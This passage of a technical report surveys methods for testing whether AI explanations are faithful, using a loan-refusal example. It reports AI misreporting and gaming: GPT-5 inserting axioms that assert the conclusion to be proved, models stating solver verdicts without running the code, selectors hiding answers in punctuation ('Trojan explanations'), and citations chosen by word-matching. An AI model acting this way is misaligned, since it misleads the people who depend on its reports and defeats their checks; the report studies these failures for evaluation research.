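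- remove everything along the direction, which gives (0, 2) and does the same to every application, whatever its income

After the second operation, both groups have an average of (0, 1). *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) reports a proof by Nora Belrose and colleagues that a concept is perfectly erased against linear classifiers only when the groups have the same average. A fixed linear eraser can still leave information about a concept in forms it does not target.

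Bhan and colleagues use subtraction. They subtract a growing fraction $\lambda$ of the difference, from none of it to all of it, and fit a straight line to the probability of the answer:

$$p(\lambda) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \lambda$$

If the probability of refusal falls from 0.90 to 0.50 as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, the slope $\beta_1$ is −0.40, and the concept supported the refusal. As printed, the paper's formulas count a concept as important when the slope is positive, meaning that erasing it made the answer more likely. This is presumably a sign error. The method sets the importance to zero when the slope isn't statistically significant.

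A stronger eraser would remove all information about the concept, including whatever a more complicated classifier could find. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* derives how much can remain. Let $X$ be the original activation, $A$ the concept and $Z$ the activation after erasure. The mutual information $I(Z; A)$ is how much $Z$ reveals about $A$, in bits, and $H(X \mid A)$ is how uncertain $X$ remains once $A$ is known. If the erasure is perfect, then

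$$I(Z; A) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad I(Z; X) \le H(X \mid A)$$

No eraser can preserve more of the information in $X$ than what remains uncertain once $A$ is known. The proof assumes that there are finitely many activations and that no activation occurs both with and without the concept.

Suppose there are eight equally likely activations, four for low-income applications and four for the others. The activation carries three bits of information, and knowing the income leaves two of them uncertain, so at most two can remain after the income is perfectly erased. The tester wants to remove the income, but a perfect eraser may have to distort other information too. Suppose three of the four low-income applicants have an insecure job, against one of the four others. If the erased activation still revealed whether the job was secure, somebody could use it to guess the income correctly 75% of the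 time, and the erasure wouldn't be perfect.

This makes it hard to test a single claim. If the tester leaves the job information intact, the model may still infer the income from it. Erasing the income perfectly also alters the job information, so a change in the decision might come from that instead. Deleting a sentence from an explanation had a similar problem when the rest of the text implied it. Here nobody has to interpret any sentences, but the problem remains because the two facts are correlated.

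### Finding a claim inside the model

To erase "low income", a tester needs examples of activations with and without it that people have labelled. Two wordings that the labellers assign to the same concept get the same score, so the test satisfies paraphrase invariance, but only relative to those labels. A claim also involves more than a concept. For example, "The income is too low for a loan of this size" compares the income with the repayments and gives the result as the reason for refusal. To test the whole claim, the tester has to connect each part of it to something in the model.

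Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a connection holds. The tester first turns the explanation into a small model with explicit variables. In this case, it calculates the share of income that the repayments would take and refuses if the share is above one third. She then specifies which part of the language model's activations represents the share. Finally, she exchanges that part between applications:

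| Application | Income | Repayments | Share | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18,000 | 9,000 | 50% | refuse |
| B | 36,000 | 9,000 | 25% | approve |

While the language model reads application A, the tester replaces the activations that supposedly represent the share with those from application B. If the explanation is right, the model should now approve A. If this prediction holds for many pairs of applications, the small model is an abstraction of the large one, at least for the variable she tested.

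*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses an experiment of the same form on Claude Haiku 3.5. Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They had identified a feature that appeared to represent Texas, and when they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". A reader could have predicted this from the explanation "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin". Šekrst and Geld note that the features came from a second, more readable network trained to imitate the model, although the answer "Sacramento" came from the model itself. They also note that each such analysis takes a lot of human work.

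How much a success proves depends on which connections the tester may use. Suppose she may use any function, including a huge table that lists the activations for every application. To "set the share to 25%", the table could supply the activations of another application that the model approves. The model would then approve, as the explanation predicts, even if it decides on postcode and never calculates a share. The share would be calculated in the table rather than in the model. As long as the explanation's rule matches the model's decisions on the unaltered applications, a sufficiently elaborate table can make the exchanges give the predicted results too.

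The tester must therefore restrict the connection, for instance to linear directions, as Bhan and colleagues do. The restriction is an assumption about how the model stores information. False explanations pass if it is too loose, and a true explanation may fail if it is too tight, because the model stores the share in some other way. A general metric would need one restriction that suits every claim, and it isn't obvious that one exists.

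In one special case, the explanation is itself a claim about the model's internal computation. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports experiments in which Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B learned to describe the outcomes of activation patching. A tester can check such a description by carrying out the patch. Each model described its own outcomes better than the other model did after the same training. But a description of what happens when someone replaces a particular activation is very different from "the income is too low", and would mean nothing to the bank's customer.

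### Rebuilding activations from text

Researchers can also train a model to learn the connection instead of choosing it themselves. Šekrst and Geld describe one such method, the natural language autoencoder, which Kit Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2026. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, takes an activation and generates a short English description of it. The other, the reconstructor, is trained to reproduce the original activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

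Let $h$ be an activation, $\hat h$ its reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average activation. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. For three Claude models, the scores were about 0.6 to 0.8. In each model, the method covered a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the network.

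This makes it possible to run a removal test on prose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed individual claims from the descriptions and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. It rose more when they removed true claims than false ones, and more when they removed false claims related to the text than unrelated false claims. The test resembles comprehensiveness, but it measures reconstruction error instead of the model's confidence. Both trends were noisy, so the error is a weak check on any particular claim. The test also covered only claims about the text the model had read, not claims about how the model had processed it.

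Šekrst and Geld object that reconstruction requires a description only to identify an activation, not to be true about what the activation does. They imagine a description claiming that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it represents the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim. If so, a tester could delete the second, or replace it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would hardly change. They see the results of the removal test as further evidence. If the reconstruction error measured truth, removing a false claim should affect it equally little whether or not the claim was close to the topic. The share of invented details also stayed flat during training, although one would expect it to fall if the reward favoured true claims.

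An older method has the same weakness. Researchers write a label for a single unit of a network and score the label by how well it predicts when the unit is active. Šekrst and Geld note that this score can't distinguish what the unit responds to from something that merely occurs alongside it, so a label that scores well may fail on new data. False explanations can score well on simulatability for the same reason.

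The reconstructor is still useful because it converts a change in wording into a change in activations. In one experiment, Claude was about to finish a rhyming couplet, and the description of its activation included a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed this to "mouse", reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then ended the line on "mouse" about half the time. In another experiment, they replaced "rewarded" with "penalized" in the description "even numbers are rewarded", and the model's choices changed.

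Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the second result as evidence that the description had revealed a belief behind the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the added difference gives the model new information and it responds as it would to a prompt that says even numbers are penalized. The same problem arises when a tester adds the opposite of an explanation to the question, because the model may simply follow the new statement. A tester who used the reconstructor to remove "the income is too low" from the activations of the bank's model would therefore have to show that the change removes only what the model represents about income and doesn't supply a new reason to approve.

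## Explanations made of input spans and retrieved evidence

Developers can avoid many of the problems of free-form explanations by restricting what an explanation may contain. If it consists only of spans copied from the input or retrieved passages, a tester can delete any part of it by a fixed rule, without judging what a sentence means. In some designs, the part of the model that produces the answer can also read only the explanation.

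### Answering from selected spans

Lei and colleagues proposed the basic design in 2016. A selector reads the whole input and picks out some of its words, and a predictor sees only those words and gives the answer. Let $x$ be the input, $s(x)$ the selector's mask, which has a 1 for each word it keeps and a 0 for each word it hides, and $p$ the predictor. The model's answer is then

$$y = p\big(s(x) \odot x\big)$$

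where $\odot$ keeps only the words marked 1. In the loan example, the selector might pass on "earns 18,000 a year", and the predictor would refuse after reading only that.

The two parts are hard to train together because keeping or hiding a word is a yes-or-no choice, which ordinary training can't adjust gradually. Lei and colleagues used reinforcement learning, with penalties for long or scattered selections. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, object that this makes training unstable and sensitive to its settings. Their own version, FRESH, trains the parts one after another:

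1. An ordinary classifier learns the task from full texts, and a highlighting method such as attention scores the words it read.
2. An extractor keeps the words with the highest scores, or the continuous span with the highest total.
3. A new classifier learns the task from the extracted words alone, and this classifier gives the answers.

The highlights don't need to be faithful to the original classifier, because the new classifier gives the final answer and reads only what the extractor picks. Jain and colleagues therefore call these explanations faithful by construction.

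This guarantees only that no word outside the selected spans reached the predictor. It doesn't show which of the selected words mattered, and the predictor can still combine them with anything it learned in training. The guarantee also doesn't apply to the selector, which read the whole application.

### Signalling through the choice of span

Jacovi and Goldberg (2021) point out in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that a model can satisfy this guarantee with an explanation that explains nothing. Suppose the selector reads the applicant's postcode, decides to refuse the application and passes on only a comma. If it decides to accept, it passes on a full stop. The predictor learns in training that a comma means "refuse". The postcode then decides the case, even though the predictor reads only the comma.

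Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. The position of the span or the number of capital letters could carry the same signal. A lack of evidence could also carry it, if the predictor learns to approve whenever the selector passes on no evidence for refusal.

Such a code can arise without anyone designing it, because joint training rewards the selector and predictor for correct answers however they reach them. Training the parts separately, as in FRESH, removes this shared reward, but a code could still arise. The importance scores come from a classifier given the full text, so the selection of words may depend on that classifier's answer in ways that the classifier trained on those words can learn.

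To look for codes, Jacovi and Goldberg gave another network only the mask, which contains the positions of the selected words but not the words, and had it predict the model's answer. On AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics, random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The network was right 41.4% of the time for the design by Lei and colleagues, 42.4% for a related design by Bastings and colleagues, and 35.4% for FRESH. On film-review sentences, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the figures were 59.7%, 62.8% and 52.2%.

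They also tried to predict the answers from the length of the selected text and its counts of punctuation marks and capital letters. On AG News, these predictions were correct 43.3–47.7% of the time, compared with 41.4% using the same features of the full text.

These results show that the selections carry usable signals, but not that the predictors use them, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge. Some of the signal may come from the structure of the texts. If sports reports tend to name the teams at the beginning, a selector that only picks relevant words will also leave a recognisable pattern. A tester could keep the positions and punctuation of a selection from a rejected application and replace its words with words from an approved one. If the predictor still rejects the application, it is probably relying on the positions and punctuation rather than the words.

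A selector can also pass on words that only look like good evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is "only disappointed" that it is so short. Suppose the model has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and its selector has learned to imitate the highlights people make. People would avoid giving the country as a reason, so the selector passes on "disappointed", but only because "Iran" has already made the verdict negative. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the verdict positive, although the predictor never sees either word. A tester therefore has to edit the full input and rerun both the selector and the predictor.

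### Choosing the evidence after the decision

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, in a method they call predict-select-verify. The predictor first predicts an answer from the full text. The selector then looks for a span that leads the same predictor to the same answer, and the system checks that it does. Since the answer already exists, the selector can't influence it by signalling.

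The reversal also avoids a loss of accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg compiled results on nine datasets for Lei and colleagues' design, which made between 7% and 160% more errors than comparable models that read the full text. For FRESH, the increase ranged from 0% to 90%.

Letting the predictor read the whole application loses the original guarantee, because it may have used any part of the text. Suppose it refused because of the postcode, but would also refuse if it read only "earns 18,000 a year". The income span passes the check even though income played no part in the decision. The check is a yes-or-no form of sufficiency, so it has the same weakness as sufficiency. Jacovi and Goldberg claim only that the span supports the decision, not that it contains all the evidence the predictor considered.

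### Removing a retrieved passage

Many assistants search for documents and add them to the model's input before it answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The retrieved passages have known boundaries, so a tester can remove one the assistant cites and rerun the model.

Testing every passage, or every sentence of a long document, takes one run for each. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate the effects from a smaller number of random removals. They call each removable part a source:

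1. Keep or remove each source at random, with $v_i = 1$ if source $i$ stays and $v_i = 0$ if it goes.
2. Compute $f(v)$, the probability that the model would give its original response with the remaining sources.
3. Repeat this with new random choices, then fit a linear formula to the log odds:

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is the score of source $i$. Usually only a few sources matter to a statement, so the fitting method, lasso, pushes most weights to zero. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random removals were enough to score 98 sentences, two of which seemed mainly responsible for the response. The weights apply to one response only, and *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) points out that a tester must repeat the removals and the fitting for every new example.

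An example with two passages that state the same fact shows what random removal adds. Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant what income she needs for a loan, and it answers "at least 20,000". It has retrieved two passages with this figure, one from the staff handbook and one from the website. The table gives invented probabilities of this answer and the linear formula's predictions when it is fitted with equal weight on all four cases and without lasso's penalty.

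| Passages that remain | Actual probability | Prediction of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Handbook and website | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Handbook only | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Website only | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.38 |

Removing either passage alone changes nothing, so a test that removes one at a time would show that neither mattered. Removing both lowers the probability by 0.70. The random removals include the case where both are removed, and the formula gives each passage a weight of 1.79, half the total change in log odds.

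This result is better, but the formula also predicts that removing the handbook alone would lower the probability, which is false. A sum of weights can't express that either passage alone is enough. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes ContextCite as an approximation to removing one source at a time, but here the two methods give opposite results. Cohen-Wang and colleagues can detect such errors to some extent by comparing the formula's predictions with the actual probabilities after new random removals.

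Now suppose the model had already learned the bank's minimum income in training, and would give the same answer with probability 0.88 without either passage. The weights fall to about 0.10. According to Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a method shouldn't attribute a statement to any source if the statement came from the model's knowledge. But a low weight doesn't show that the statement came from there. The model may have copied the figure from the handbook, and would have used its memory only if the handbook had been missing. The tester can change the figure to 25,000 in both passages. If the model now answers "at least 25,000", it can evidently take the figure from the passages, at least when they conflict with its memory.

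Wording affects the weights here too, even though the sources have fixed boundaries, because the formula uses the probability of the exact original response. If removing the handbook makes the assistant more likely to write "a minimum of 20,000" instead of the original wording, the handbook gets a positive weight although the claim hasn't changed.

ContextCite can also score a single statement within a response, keeping the earlier part of the response fixed. If an earlier sentence contains the figure, the model can copy it from there even after both passages are removed.

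### Citations that support an answer without being used

ContextCite looks for passages that caused a statement, whereas most evaluations of citations test whether the cited passage supports it. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) lists many metrics of support, often based on a language model or an entailment classifier, and calls support "faithfulness". In this report, support makes a citation correct but is not enough to make it faithful.

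Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, make the same distinction. They define a citation as faithful if it meets three conditions:

- the cited document is among those the system retrieved
- the document supports the statement
- the document had a causal effect on the statement

A model that answers from memory and then cites a document that agrees violates only the causal condition. If it has memorized that Berlin is the capital of Germany, its output looks the same whether or not it used the document. Some systems always write the answer first and then search for supporting documents, and Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design.

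They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters trained to answer with citations, on questions from the Natural Questions dataset, each with five retrieved documents. They took cited statements of two to four tokens from the answers, such as "Emperor penguin", and added them to the end of other documents without any context. Then they had the model answer again. If it cited an altered document for the added words, they took this as a sign that it was matching words to find a citation instead of naming the document it had used.

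When they added the words to a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The rate was 57% for documents that the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for other information.

Wallat and colleagues say this shows that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, which is too strong. They measured how often planted words led to a citation, and a model that cites a document because of planted words may still have used the documents it normally cites. The planted words might also have influenced the new answer. Wallat and colleagues concede that their test assumes the insertion doesn't change how the model produces its answer, and that checking this would require looking at the model's internal states. The experiment is good evidence that Command R+ often cites by matching words, but it doesn't show how many ordinary citations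 are unfaithful.

A more direct test would check both whether a passage supports the statement and, using ContextCite, whether it caused the model to make it. If a cited passage supports "at least 20,000" but has almost no weight, the model may not have used it, once the tester has ruled out that the model fell back on a duplicate or its memory when the passage was removed. If a passage has a large weight but doesn't support the statement, this suggests that the model misread it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that models became much better at checking their own statements when they reread the sources ContextCite had identified.

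### Prose guided by spans

Spans are easy to delete but often hard to read. Sun adds that highlighting a single word can't show how that word relates to another, for example that a name in a claim matches a name in the evidence. Two recent systems therefore find important spans and have the model write prose about them.

*Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces G-TEx, which starts with a model trained only to give answers. That model's attention weights provide the highlights, which can be single words, pairs of words or pairs of spans. Yuan and colleagues join the highlighted words in a graph and add a layer that passes information between connected words. They then train the whole model to write an answer and an explanation.

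They evaluated the prose explanations with the counterfactual test, which inserts adjectives into the input and checks whether the new explanation mentions them. The table gives the share of all examples that failed the test with T5-large.

| System | e-SNLI | ComVE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.7% | 69.0% |
| G-TEx with single words | 11.1% | 57.5% |
| G-TEx with pairs of words | 11.0% | 76.9% |
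| G-TEx with pairs of spans | 10.1% | 76.4% |

All three versions helped on e-SNLI, but pairs made results worse on ComVE. Yuan and colleagues suggest that pairs are less useful there because one part of the input is the same question every time. With another model, BART-large, all three versions did better than ordinary training on both tasks.

However, the highlights describe the model before it received the extra layer and learned to write explanations. The final model may base its answers on different words. The counterfactual test can't rule this out, and any method that makes explanations mention more of the input would also improve the test score. Human judges found less redundancy in the new explanations, so repetition probably doesn't account for all of the improvement.

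*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) presents CLUE, a method for explaining why a model is uncertain about a claim. The model takes the claim and two pieces of evidence and predicts whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. CLUE uses attention weights to identify pairs of related spans, and GPT-4o labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. CLUE then adds the three most important pairs to the prompt, and the model generates its verdict and an explanation. A second version also steers the model's attention towards these spans during generation.

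Sun and colleagues measure uncertainty as the entropy of the three verdicts, which is highest when all three are equally likely:

$$u(X) = -\sum_y P(y \mid X)\log P(y \mid X)$$

They insert words as in the correlational counterfactual test, but correlate mentions of those words with the change in entropy instead of the shift in probabilities. The resulting score suits an explanation of uncertainty but can't validate an explanation of the verdict. Suppose an inserted word changes the probabilities of "supports", "refutes" and "neutral" from 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 to 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. The verdict reverses but the entropy stays the same, so the test registers no effect from the word.

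Across three models and two datasets, ordinary prompting gave correlations between −0.13 and −0.03. CLUE with steering raised them to between 0.02 and 0.10. The change was consistent, but a correlation of 0.10 still accounts for only 1% of the variance. Even with steering, the explanations mentioned only 15–44% of the supplied span pairs, and 20–77% of the pairs they mentioned were not among those supplied.

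Twelve people ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, one from ordinary prompting and one from each of the two versions of CLUE. For overall quality, they put a CLUE explanation first 68% of the time. Random ranking would give 67%, because two of the three explanations came from CLUE, so this result is little evidence of the clear preference that Sun and colleagues report. The preference was somewhat clearer for helpfulness (73%) and lack of redundancy (76%).

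In both systems, deleting the spans doesn't test what the prose claims about them. Suppose the bank's model cites "earns 18,000 a year" and "repayments of 9,000 a year". It could write that the income is too low for the repayments, or that the income would be acceptable but the repayments are too high for someone with an insecure job. Deleting the two spans has the same results whichever reason the model gives. CLUE has a further problem because its labels come from GPT-4o. An explanation that attributes uncertainty to a conflict between two passages may therefore describe GPT-4o's interpretation of them rather than that of the model under study.

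### What spans leave out

Explanations made only of spans have no linking prose, so they can't include inferences that connect pieces of evidence. Highlighting the two spans about income and repayments doesn't show that the repayments would take half the income. Highlights also can't include background knowledge, such as the lenders' rule about repayments, or mark something missing from the application, such as the employer's name, even if that omission is why the model refused.

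The results in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* (Kunz, Jirénius et al., 2022) give an idea of how much outside information can matter. Kunz and colleagues trained a classifier on ECQA, the commonsense questions with long explanations. Its accuracy was 34% without explanations and 95% with human-written ones. Part of this gain must come from explanations that give the answer away, since people wrote them to justify or refute particular options. With explanations from another model, accuracy was 46–47% after the classifier learned to use them.

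For one of the two models that wrote explanations, human judges found that 64% of the explanations with new information were factually wrong. A false claim can still be part of a faithful explanation if the classifier relied on it. If explanations could contain only spans from the question, they could not show that a false belief had influenced the answer.

Developers can instead keep the two-part design but use prose as the explanation, so that the predictor receives only the prose. Kunz and colleagues describe such systems as faithful by construction but less accurate. They have the same guarantee as span-based systems and the same loophole, because the component that writes the prose may already have determined the answer. It wouldn't need a code of commas and full stops to pass the answer on, because prose can reveal it directly, as most of the human explanations in e-SNLI do.

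## Explanations that are executed, such as programs and proofs

Developers can also have the model write its reasoning in a formal language, such as a programming language, and have a separate program run it to produce the answer. Unlike a set of spans, such an explanation can contain rules and calculations, and a tester can change any line and run it again.

### From question to program to answer

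Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, built a system of this kind. In one of their examples, Rob takes two hours to shingle a house, Royce takes 40 minutes more than double that, and the question is how many minutes Royce takes. With an ordinary chain of thought, the model muddled hours and minutes and answered 120. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model splits the question into smaller ones and writes them as comments. Each comment notes which earlier answers it depends on and quotes the words that support it.
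2. Under each comment, the model writes code, here `minutes_rob = 2 * 60` and `minutes_royce = minutes_rob * 2 + 40`.
3. A Python interpreter runs the code and returns 280.

Other tasks need other languages, such as the logic language Datalog. To decide whether an apple would sink in water, the model writes the two densities as Datalog facts and adds the rule that the answer is yes if the apple is denser than water.

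Let $T$ be the model's translation of the question $x$ into a chain $C$, and $S$ the solver that runs it:

$$C = T(x), \qquad y = S(C)$$

The answer $y$ depends on the question only through the chain $C$, and the same chain always gives the same answer. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the chain is guaranteed to be a faithful explanation of the answer. But the guarantee covers only the code, because the interpreter skips the comments, and a comment can misdescribe the line below it.

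The table gives the accuracy of Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. For the last column, the model wrote the program but then had to predict the answer itself.

| Task | Chain of thought | Program and solver | Program, no solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 63.3% | 72.3% | 21.5% |
| Date Understanding | 59.9% | 81.6% | 57.9% |
| CLUTRR (family relations) | 48.5% | 58.9% | 40.9% |
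| SayCan (robot planning) | 86.4% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | 72.5% | 63.0% | not tested |

Programs did better than chains of thought on nine of the ten datasets. Without a solver, Codex couldn't state most GSM8K answers after writing its programs, which is some evidence that it hadn't worked them out beforehand.

StrategyQA was the exception. Syntax errors accounted for 29% of the cases in which only the chain of thought was right, probably because Codex had seen little Datalog in training. Lyu and colleagues add that many of these questions are hard because the model must recall facts, and a solver doesn't help with that.

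These results are now dated, and the advantage was already shrinking at the time. On maths problems, the average relative gain over the best alternative prompting method was 16.1% for the weakest of four other models and 4.6% for GPT-4.

### The loan decision as a program

Suppose the bank's model writes this program for an applicant who earns 18,000 and would repay 6,000 a year:

```python
income = 18000
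repayments = 6000
years_in_job = 7
ratio = repayments / income
refuse = ratio > 0.30
```

The ratio is 0.33, so the program refuses. A tester can now edit it and run it again:

| Edit | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | refuse |
| Delete the line on job history | 0.33 | refuse |
| Change the threshold from 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.33 | approve |
| Rename `income` to `a` and `ratio` to `b` throughout | 0.33 | refuse |
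| Delete the line that computes the ratio | none | error |

Deleting the line about job history doesn't change the program's output. This is stronger evidence than the same result in a chain of thought, because a language model might infer the deleted fact from the rest of the text, but an interpreter can't. No other line uses the variable, so the deleted line had no effect on the output, and it would be false to claim that the program weighed the applicant's steady job.

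Renaming the variables has no effect either, whatever application the program runs on. This gives programs a form of the invariance that prose lacks, and nobody has to judge whether the meaning has changed. Other rewordings are harder to handle. The line `refuse = repayments > 0.30 * income` makes the same decisions as the last two lines for anyone with an income, but it has no separate line for the ratio, so a tester who scores line by line would get different scores for the two versions. She can prove that these two agree in this way, but no algorithm can settle the question for every pair of programs.

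If the tester deletes the line that computes the ratio, the program produces an error instead of a decision. To measure that line's effect, she has to supply another value for the ratio, and the result depends on which value she picks, as it did for claims in prose.

Overdetermination is easier to deal with in a program than in prose. If the program also refused anyone with two missed payments, the tester could see the "or" joining the two reasons in the code instead of having to discover it by trying every combination.

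Running the program doesn't test its names, because they have no effect on the result. A variable called `ratio` could hold a number computed from the postcode, and the program would still run. The reader has to check how the code defines each name.

The invariance also applies only to a finished program. When Lyu and colleagues changed the variable names in the examples they showed Codex, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.3% to 70.3%, so it evidently wrote some different programs. Deleting a comment from a finished program never changes the result, but removing the comments from the examples lowered accuracy on CLUTRR from 58.9% to 9.3%.

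### Proofs

A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated axioms. A tester can delete an axiom and have Lean check the proof again. If the check fails, that proof needed the axiom, although a different proof of the same conclusion might not need it.

Lean can't check whether the axioms mean the same as the original text. For this reason, *Logic-LM* (2023), an earlier system that passes problems to a logic solver, claims to guarantee faithful reasoning only when the problem is formulated correctly.

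However, an inaccurate translation can still be a faithful explanation. If the bank's policy sets the threshold at 0.40 and the model writes 0.30, the program misstates the policy, but it did produce the refusal, and the customer can see exactly where the mistake is. An inaccurate translation undermines faithfulness when the model adopts it to reach an answer it already has.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) looked for translation errors that let a proof succeed when it would fail with an accurate translation. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translated the premises of 303 logic problems from English into Lean axioms, then tried to prove or disprove a conclusion. When the models wrote the axioms and proof in a single pass, they showed no sign of systematic cheating. They usually reported failure when they couldn't find a proof, and a judge model found the translation accurate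 in 77% of the 124 wrong proofs.

The results changed when Kim and colleagues split the work into two stages and told the models not to change the first stage's axioms while writing the proof. GPT-5 added axioms of its own in 107 of 909 runs. Of the 105 additions they examined, 59 simply stated the conclusion to be proved. Splitting the work also lowered accuracy on the larger dataset, from 85.3% to 69.9% for GPT-5 and from 86.6% to 76.4% for DeepSeek-R1.

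A program can detect added axioms by comparing the two stages, but mistranslated premises are much harder to find. One problem mentions "a design by Max", which DeepSeek-R1 translated as a design that Max adores. In its chain of thought, the model concluded that the answer was uncertain, but it answered "true". The correct answer was "false". The judge model missed the mistranslation. Deciding whether an axiom matches a sentence requires judging meaning, just as comparing two sentences does.

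In legal reasoning, *Know Your Limits* (2026) reports invented axioms too. It also found that some models wrote code for a solver, never ran it, and gave a definite verdict as if the solver had produced it. When the researchers ran the code, the result was "neutral". The guarantee therefore holds only if the system takes its answer directly from the solver, not from the model's report.

### Steps that a language model carries out

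Most explanations are not code. Some designs keep the reasoning in ordinary language but control what the model can see at each step. Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, separate choosing facts from drawing conclusions:

1. A selection model reads the question and a list of facts, and picks some of the facts by their labels, so it can't invent any.
2. An inference model reads only the selected facts, without the question, and writes what follows from them.
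3. The system adds this conclusion to the list, and the two models repeat their steps.
4. A third model checks whether the latest conclusion settles the question. If so, it matches that conclusion to one of the answer options.

When the system is asked how to reduce congestion at an airport, it first concludes that a runway is a pathway for aeroplanes. It then combines this with the fact that more pathways usually mean less congestion, and chooses "increasing the number of runways".

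To check that their system's answers depended on the facts it was given, Creswell and Shanahan supplied facts from an unrelated problem. Its accuracy on school science questions dropped from 72.4% to 9.4%. A model trained to write a proof and an answer in a single pass dropped less, from 64.6% to 30.0%, so it must have got many answers from the question or from memory.

The restrictions had little effect on accuracy. With a search over several possible chains, the system scored 83.2%, or 72.9% when the list included irrelevant facts. A model that wrote whole proofs at once, with the same kind of search and final step, scored 82.9% and 76.2%. But its proofs contained invented facts in 18% of problems without irrelevant facts and 40% of problems with them, compared with 1% and 0% for the restricted system.

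Creswell and Shanahan also compared their system with EntailmentWriter, which produces entailment trees. These trees show how facts combine into intermediate conclusions and finally into a hypothesis, which EntailmentWriter receives before it writes the tree. On logic problems, its last step often helped to answer the question but didn't follow from the facts it had selected.

No interpreter checks the inference model's steps, and Creswell and Shanahan acknowledge that they can't guarantee each one is correct. Paraphrase becomes a problem again, because the inference model might conclude that a loan is too large from "the repayments are a third of the income" but not from the equivalent "the income is three times the repayments". The selection model also reads the question, so it could in principle signal an answer through its choice of facts, although training the two models separately makes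 this less likely.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses isolation in a similar way. A model breaks a question into sub-questions and answers each one in a new session, without seeing the original question. It then answers the original question using these results. In the loan example, the sub-question "Is 6,000 more than 30% of 18,000?" doesn't mention the applicant's postcode, so the postcode can't affect that answer.

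They compared this method with an ordinary chain of thought and with sub-questions answered in a single session. They used an early version of Claude and averaged the figures over four sets of questions. The two sensitivity scores use the tests by Lanham and colleagues, and a higher score means the answer depended more on the reasoning. The last row gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the input contained a biasing feature, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer.

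| Measure | Chain of thought | Sub-questions, one session | Sub-questions, separate sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Effect of bias on accuracy | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Answering sub-questions in separate sessions lowered accuracy by 4.2 points and made the model much harder to bias. The question-and-answer format alone didn't have this benefit, since bias affected the model more when it answered sub-questions in one session than when it used an ordinary chain of thought.

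Bias can still enter even with separate sessions. The model reads the whole question when it chooses the sub-questions and again when it gives the final answer, so it can ignore results that don't suit that answer. Kunz and colleagues note the same problem in systems where a second model receives both the input and the explanation, because the input can influence the answer directly.

### Named concepts

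Another design, the concept bottleneck model, bases every decision on a short list of named concepts. The first part of the model scores each concept, and the second part makes the decision using only these scores. For a loan, the concepts might be "low income", "insecure job" and "missed payments". A tester can change one score, keep the others fixed and see whether the decision changes, without interpreting any prose.

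However, a score can contain information that the concept's name doesn't mention, a problem known as leakage. Suppose two applicants have the same income but different postcodes. The first part gives one of them 0.80 for "low income" and the other 0.95, and the second part refuses anyone above 0.90. Lowering the second applicant's score reverses her refusal, so the concept passes the deletion test. But the other applicant has the same income and got the loan, so the postcode made the difference.

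Training the two parts together can accidentally produce leakage, just as it can produce codes in span selectors. Rounding each score to yes or no limits how much information it can carry, but ten rounded scores can still encode $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ different messages.

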